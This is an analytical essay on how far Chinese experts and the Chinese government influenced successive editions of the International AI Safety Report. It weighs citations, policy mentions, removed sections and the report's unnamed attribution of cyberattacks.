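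Governments and international organisations nominated only the panel, but the same release refers to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries", which wrongly implies that Beijing also nominated Yao, Zhang and Ng. An earlier release, the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, called the interim report "new research supported by over 30 nations", which does not distinguish support for the project from support for its conclusions.

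Some accounts were more careful. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* attributes the backing to the panel, describing the report as "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. IISD, a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, wrote only that the panel has members from the countries concerned, including China.

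### What China's continued presence shows

China's place on the 2026 list shows that it was willing to remain part of the project, or at least that it saw no reason to leave. This is somewhat significant, because countries could leave, as the United States did. But 29 of the 30 countries stayed, and staying required almost nothing of them. China's place on the list therefore doesn't show that its government agrees with the findings, or even that it has read them.

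Beijing may also have stayed for diplomatic reasons. Keeping its seat after the United States withdrew allowed China to look like the more cooperative of the two powers, although in 2024 the United States had joined both Seoul statements and China had joined neither. China also takes part in other scientific assessments. Two Chinese scientists sit on the UN's panel on AI, according to CGAIG's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), but that is a separate commitment.

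It is harder for the Chinese government to dismiss the report as a purely Western product because its nominee could comment on the drafts. Foreign diplomats could remind Chinese officials of this when raising a risk that the report covers. The pressure is mild, and the United States evidently resisted it.

There is even less evidence that China has acted on the findings. In the speech MIRI quotes, President Xi Jinping raised loss of control and called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The report covers similar topics, but that doesn't show he drew on it. MIRI traces China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the British government commissioned the report, and the problem of control was already in the Bletchley Declaration. A Chinese policy document citing the report, or an official crediting it, would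 be much better evidence, but neither seems to be public.

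## Chinese sources and concerns in the text of each edition

The published reports mention Chinese companies, models and policies in several passages, most often in the 2026 edition. Nothing in those passages shows that Zeng, Yao, Zhang or Ng added the mentions. Bengio is known to have written one of them, the sentence about the Chinese company DeepSeek at the front of the January 2025 edition.

### Four kinds of evidence

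Any careful report on general-purpose AI will mention China, whoever writes it, because most widely used models come from the United States and China. A mention of China is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese expert influenced the text. The table ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The text cites a Chinese source | The 2026 edition cites a story in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper | Who chose the source, and why |
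| The text describes a Chinese policy, company or model | The 2026 edition describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Who wrote the passage, and whether other writers would have included it anyway |
| The text changes in a direction that Chinese experts had publicly urged | No clear case; an entry on "red lines" in the 2026 edition comes closest | Whether other people wanted the same change |
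| A participant or the chair attributes a statement or change to a named person | Ciarán Seoighe's account of Ireland's objection over fundamental rights | Whether the account is accurate |

A citation or description in the report doesn't show who suggested it, because too many people could have. For the 2026 edition, any writer, senior adviser, panel member or external reviewer could have pointed to a Chinese document. So could the dozens of informal reviewers whom Bengio and colleagues thank, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor who has worked with Zeng.

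A shortage of Chinese references doesn't show that the Chinese experts had little influence. Yao, for example, might recommend a paper from Berkeley or persuade the writers to drop a weak forecast, and the resulting passage would contain no Chinese source or concern.

A change in the text is better evidence only if Chinese experts publicly called for it beforehand and few other people did. Two passages in the 2026 edition show how hard these conditions are to meet.

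Bengio and colleagues write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and that these models need extra tests because bad actors can retrain them and remove their protections. Yao and Zhang took a similar position in the London statement, but the statement dates from two months after the edition came out, so it can't have prompted this passage.

The 2026 edition lists red lines in a table of ways to mitigate risk, with a note that they are hard to agree on and to enforce. The dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai had already called for red lines, so Yao and Zhang may have suggested the entry. But Bengio founded those dialogues with them, and according to the entry, some regulations already contain such prohibitions. The idea could therefore have reached the table without any Chinese expert's help.

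An attribution to a named person is the strongest of the four because it links the change to someone who could have made it, but its reliability still depends on that person's memory and honesty.

### What the compared passages contain

The counts in the next table cover only the passages it lists, which are sentences, captions and table entries that mention China or a Chinese company or model. They exclude contributor lists and references.

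| Edition | Passage | Mentions | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Global AI divide | 5 | China as a centre of AI research and development |
| Interim report, May 2024 | Societal risk factors | 1 | China in a list of places that are regulating AI |
| First full report, January 2025 | Forewords, "About this report" and chair's note | 1 | DeepSeek's R1 model |
| First key update, October 2025 | Running text | 0 | – |
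| Second edition, February 2026 | Influence and manipulation | 0 | – |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Cyberattacks | 0 | – |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Technical and institutional challenges, from market failures to the end | 3 | China's share of notable models; steps to gather evidence on risks |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Risk management practices | 4 | Framework 2.0 (three times) and company pledges (once) |
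| Second edition, February 2026 | Open-weight models | 5 | DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models |

These passages differ in length and subject, so the numbers don't measure how much attention China gets in each edition. They show that the Chinese material is in passages about who develops AI, who regulates it and who releases model weights.

#### The interim report

In 2024 Bengio and the other contributors described AI research and development as concentrated in "a few Western countries and China". They noted that China published the most AI research by volume, counting journal articles, conference papers and online repositories. The other comparisons in the section favour the United States, which had the largest share of elite researchers. US institutions had produced 54% of large language and multimodal models in 2022, and US companies were the main buyers of Nvidia's H100, one of the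 most powerful AI chips.

One sentence describes a concern that AI systems used all over the world mainly reflect the "values, cultures and goals" of large Western corporations. A critic of American dominance would agree, but the concern is also common in Europe, Africa and Latin America, so the sentence isn't evidence of a Chinese author.

The section also omits the United States' restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, though it discusses unequal access to computing power at length, including the price of an H100. Anyone trying to get Beijing's concerns into the report would probably have raised these restrictions first. The writers may have considered the subject too political for a scientific assessment, and nobody outside the process knows whether a Chinese participant raised it.

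On regulation, the interim report only names China, along with the European Union, the United States and Canada, as a place that had begun or completed efforts to regulate AI. It doesn't describe any Chinese rule, although one of its writers, Ng, was a Chinese policy specialist whose employer had recently published its long survey of AI safety in China.

The report's scope is the likely reason. The report excludes political, legal and social measures from its chapter on reducing risks, although it calls them "equally important". Ng may have had much to contribute on Chinese regulation that did not fit within this scope.

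#### DeepSeek and the chair's note

The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025 with a "chair's note" that Bengio had added about developments since the main text was finished. Most of the note is about o3, a new OpenAI model that did better on hard tests when it had more computing power to work on each problem. The extra computing power is expensive, and Bengio mentioned DeepSeek's R1, also released that January, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down.

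The note is in the first person and carries the chair's title, so Bengio, a Canadian, clearly wrote it. This is the strongest kind of evidence in the ranking above. He mentions R1 without saying that DeepSeek is Chinese, and he had an obvious reason to mention it without any advice from China, because the model was among the most discussed AI releases of that month.

The January 2025 edition has a new section on how open-weight models affect the risks from AI. In the interim report, the contributors discussed such models only in passing and expressly declined to assess their overall impact. The writers settled on the new section before R1 came out, so R1 can't have prompted it. In his foreword, Bengio presents the section as one of several additions by "the experts contributing to this report".

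#### The first key update

The running text of the first key update, which the UK government published in October 2025, does not mention China or any Chinese company or model. This is surprising, because the update is mainly about reasoning models, and DeepSeek's R1 was one of the best known. It discusses only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at any length.

Ng did not write for this update but did write for the 2026 edition, where China appears repeatedly. Her involvement is not enough to explain the difference, because she also helped to write the interim report, which contains almost nothing on Chinese policy. The update is also short, and it names the three American developers mainly because each had released a model with extra safeguards against misuse in making weapons. It has no section on regulation or open-weight models, the topics under which most of the Chinese material in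 the 2026 edition appears.

#### Open-weight models in 2026

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call Chinese developers "particularly important providers of open-weight models". They report that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and that in August 2025 a Qwen model was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. They estimate that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

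These statements are favourable to two Chinese companies, but they report benchmark results that any competent writer would have included. The same edition gives China's share of the notable models developed in 2024 as 24.2%, compared with 64.5% for the United States, using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI.

The discussion of risks is more general. The writers explain that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and that a developer can't recall it after release. These warnings apply to R1 and Qwen as much as to Meta's Llama, but the section doesn't assess the safeguards of either Chinese model. It describes tests by only one company, OpenAI, which retrained its own open-weight models for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability.

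This is more simply explained by OpenAI having published a test result that the writers could cite than by a wish to favour Chinese developers. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether the writers had comparable tests of R1 or Qwen when they drafted the section.

### Framework 2.0 and the pledges by 17 companies

The International AI Safety Report 2026 has its clearest Chinese policy content in the section on risk management practices. The section mentions China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in its summary box, its account of governance initiatives and its list of developments since the last edition. It describes the framework as voluntary guidance on categorising and responding to risks while developing and deploying AI. It also reports that 17 Chinese AI companies made pledges in December 2024 and updated them in 2025. The AI Industry Alliance of China, an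 industry body, coordinated the pledges.

Four explanations are plausible:

- **Ng** knows Chinese AI policy and works for an organisation that explains it to foreigners.
- **Singer** also knows it and had recently studied how China's AI safety institute came about.
- **A reviewer or panel member** may have asked for it. Singer's employer, the Carnegie Endowment, was an external reviewer, and Zeng has advised the Chinese government on AI governance for years.
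- **The documents' importance** may be enough. A survey of how governments and companies manage AI risk would look incomplete without the world's second-largest developer of notable models.

The last explanation best fits Framework 2.0. The framework came out in September 2025, after the previous edition, and the report has a fixed heading for new developments. The report gives similar treatment to the EU's code of practice, the G7's reporting framework, South Korea's AI law, a Californian statute and a guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so leaving China out would have been harder to explain than including it.

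The reference for the framework, an English-language news story in Global Times, supports this view. The report cites the ASEAN guide directly and South Korea's law in a Georgetown University translation, and a specialist who reads Chinese could easily have found the framework's original text. Ng may still have written the sentence and chosen a source that foreign readers could check, but the citation shows no special expertise.

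The pledges are more obscure than Framework 2.0, so they are somewhat better evidence that a China specialist worked on the section. Some invented figures illustrate the difference, starting from a 50% chance, before anyone read the text, that a specialist was involved. If Framework 2.0 was 95% likely to appear with a specialist and 90% likely without one, finding it raises that chance to only 51%. If the pledges were 80% likely to appear with a specialist and 40% likely without one, finding them raises it from 50% to 67%. Neither item helps to show whether any such specialist was Ng, Singer or a reviewer.

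The Chinese pledges get one sentence, which doesn't name the companies or describe what they promised. But a table that runs over several pages sets out the safety frameworks of 12 developers, none of them Chinese, and a footnote names every company that had signed the EU's code. This coverage does little to promote China's record on AI safety.

That table leaves out the pledges because it covers only companies that signed a set of commitments at the Seoul summit and then published a framework. The effect is still unflattering, since the 12 developers listed are American, Canadian, South Korean and Emirati, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are described elsewhere as among the leading providers of open-weight models.

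#### The widening of the chapter

The Chinese documents could appear in 2026 partly because the report had begun to cover policy. The last main chapter was called "Technical approaches to mitigate risks" in the interim report, "Technical approaches to risk management" in January 2025, and "Risk management" in 2026, when it included a part on laws and government guidance.

In his printed dissent of May 2024, the Irish panel member Seoighe asked for future editions to cover regulatory responses as well as technical ones. The text later changed in that direction, so Ireland has a better claim than China to have influenced this part of the report.

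The match between Seoighe's request and the later text is only weak evidence that he caused the change. Many readers of a report for policymakers would want it to cover policy, and governments had adopted far more AI rules by 2026 than they had in 2024. The mere presence of a Chinese framework is much weaker evidence that Ng or Zeng influenced the text.

### The missing section on the global divide

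The interim report had a section on the "global AI divide", and the January 2025 edition had one on the "global AI R&D divide", but the 2026 edition has neither. The subject matters to Beijing, which proposed a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. If China strongly influenced the report, the section would probably have survived.

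Bengio says the scope is narrower because the report now focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. He and his colleagues do not mention the divide in their examples of what this excludes. But a comparison of the contents lists shows that six subjects from the January 2025 edition lost their own sections: the divide, bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright and market concentration.

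The stated principle doesn't fully explain which subjects stayed. Labour market effects kept a section, although unemployment is no more a "frontier" risk than unequal access to computing power. One can reasonably distinguish the two, because job losses depend directly on how capable the systems become, whereas the divide has more to do with money, electricity and broadband. Bengio does not say who made that distinction.

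There are three reasons not to treat the cut as a Chinese defeat:

1. Other panel countries had at least as much to lose. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are on the poorer side of the divide, and India was about to host the summit at which the edition would be presented. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data essential. Even the host country did not get a section on it.

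2. The old section was not clearly good for China. It placed China with the West among the countries where AI development is concentrated, while Chinese diplomats like to present their country as a partner of the developing world. A Chinese participant might have wanted to keep the section, rewrite it or drop it.

3. Part of the subject survived. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They argue that without open-weight models, communities in poorer regions risk missing out on the benefits of AI. They also ask for more research on how risks vary in those regions.

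A Chinese developer would like the argument about open-weight models best. It presents the free release of powerful models, which DeepSeek and Alibaba practise, as a way for more of the world to take part in AI development. But the report cites research for this argument, and Meta has used similar ones for years.

The section's removal is weak evidence against strong Chinese control over the report's scope. The evidence would be much stronger if Zeng or the Chinese government had publicly asked Bengio to keep the section and he had refused. Based on the public record described so far, the cut looks like a decision about the whole report that happened to affect a subject China cares about.

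### Hackers without a nationality

Passages on hacking and propaganda are a good place to look for signs of a Chinese veto, because Western governments and companies regularly accuse groups linked to the Chinese state of both. If the report named such groups, China's nominee evidently couldn't keep the names out, or didn't try.

The 2026 edition does not name any country as an attacker in its sections on cyberattacks or on influence and manipulation. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write of "state-sponsored attackers" and of threat groups associated with nation-states, and say there is now strong evidence that such groups use AI in their operations. On influence and manipulation, they refer to "malicious actors" and "political actors".

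The International AI Safety Report states that in November 2025 an AI developer described an intrusion in which its models had done 80–90% of the work, with humans stepping in only at critical points. The details match a campaign that Anthropic disclosed that month and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The report's sentence omits Anthropic's name and the attacker's country.

A Chinese objection could explain this. Zeng or someone else on the panel might have commented that the attribution was unproven, and Bengio might have agreed. The writers might also have left the country out without being asked, because they expected an objection or didn't want to embarrass a participating government.

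But the two sections do not name any country as an attacker, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, which Western companies and governments accuse of similar operations. Naming Russian hackers but not Chinese ones would have been strong evidence of special treatment. Leaving out all states is easier to explain, because the nominees of about 30 governments comment on the drafts, and an attacker's nationality is largely irrelevant to the report's purpose of assessing what AI can do.

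The first key update, published by the UK government in October 2025, a month before the Anthropic case was disclosed, already referred to "state-linked and criminal groups" without naming a state. None of its writers had a listed employer in mainland China or Hong Kong, so it is unlikely that a Chinese writer introduced the wording. A panel member's comment could still have led to it, because the panel gave feedback on the update too.

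The quality of the evidence may be another reason. Much of the public information about AI-assisted hacking comes from AI companies' own security reports. The report series marks such sources with an asterisk to warn readers that a company produced them, and the source for the November intrusion has one. A cautious writer could accept Anthropic's account of what its own models did, which it was well placed to know, but still hesitate to repeat its claim about who was behind the attack. Bengio and colleagues also note, in their section on biological and chemical weapons, that data on how states use AI is often classified.

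This doesn't explain everything, since the report could have said that Anthropic "attributed the attack to" a Chinese group, as newspapers did. It uses that kind of attribution in a table on cyber threats, which quotes company reports at length, including one that names Claude, Anthropic's model, as the tool a hacker used. The writers seem to have been more willing to name products than countries.

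The test therefore came out neutral. A passage naming Chinese state hackers would have been evidence against a veto, but neither of these two sections names them. The omission is only slight evidence for a veto, because a general reluctance to accuse states would also explain it.

Beijing might also be sensitive about surveillance, since Chinese companies are major suppliers of AI surveillance technology. The 2026 section on risk management mentions unlawful surveillance once, as an example of a serious risk that AI companies' safety frameworks tend to neglect. It cites a Carnegie Endowment study of the worldwide spread of AI surveillance but does not name any country. The criticism is aimed at the companies that wrote the frameworks in the section's table, and none of those companies is Chinese.

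### First-hand accounts of changes

Bengio's forewords are the chair's most direct statements about how other people's comments affected the text, but their praise is general. In the interim report, he wrote that the panel's "diverse perspectives and careful review" had broadened and strengthened the result. Zeng was one of 32 people on that panel, and if his contribution was about average, it would be hard to identify even with the drafts.

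In the first full edition, published by the UK government in January 2025, Bengio thanked the companies and civil society organisations that had reviewed it. He wrote that their feedback had made the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been". The Beijing company Zhipu.ai was one of the 33 reviewers, but Bengio did not say what each reviewer's feedback had added.

The 2026 foreword is even less specific. It credits the guidance of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, but does not describe what that guidance changed.

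Bengio's thanks are some evidence that the panel as a whole affected the report, since he could have thanked its members without claiming that they had changed anything. But a chair would also write this to keep volunteers and their governments content. The thanks show only that an individual Chinese expert belonged to a group that had some effect.

Seoighe's interview is much more useful, although it concerns Ireland. He named the subject of the objection, said who had dealt with it and said the change appeared in later versions of the text. A similar account from Zeng about a passage on loss of control, or from Ng about the 17 companies, would be far stronger evidence than anything in the passages compared here. Ideally it would quote the original comment so that readers could compare it with the printed sentence. Confirmation from Bengio or one of the lead writers would also help, because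 participants have an interest in claiming credit for good passages.
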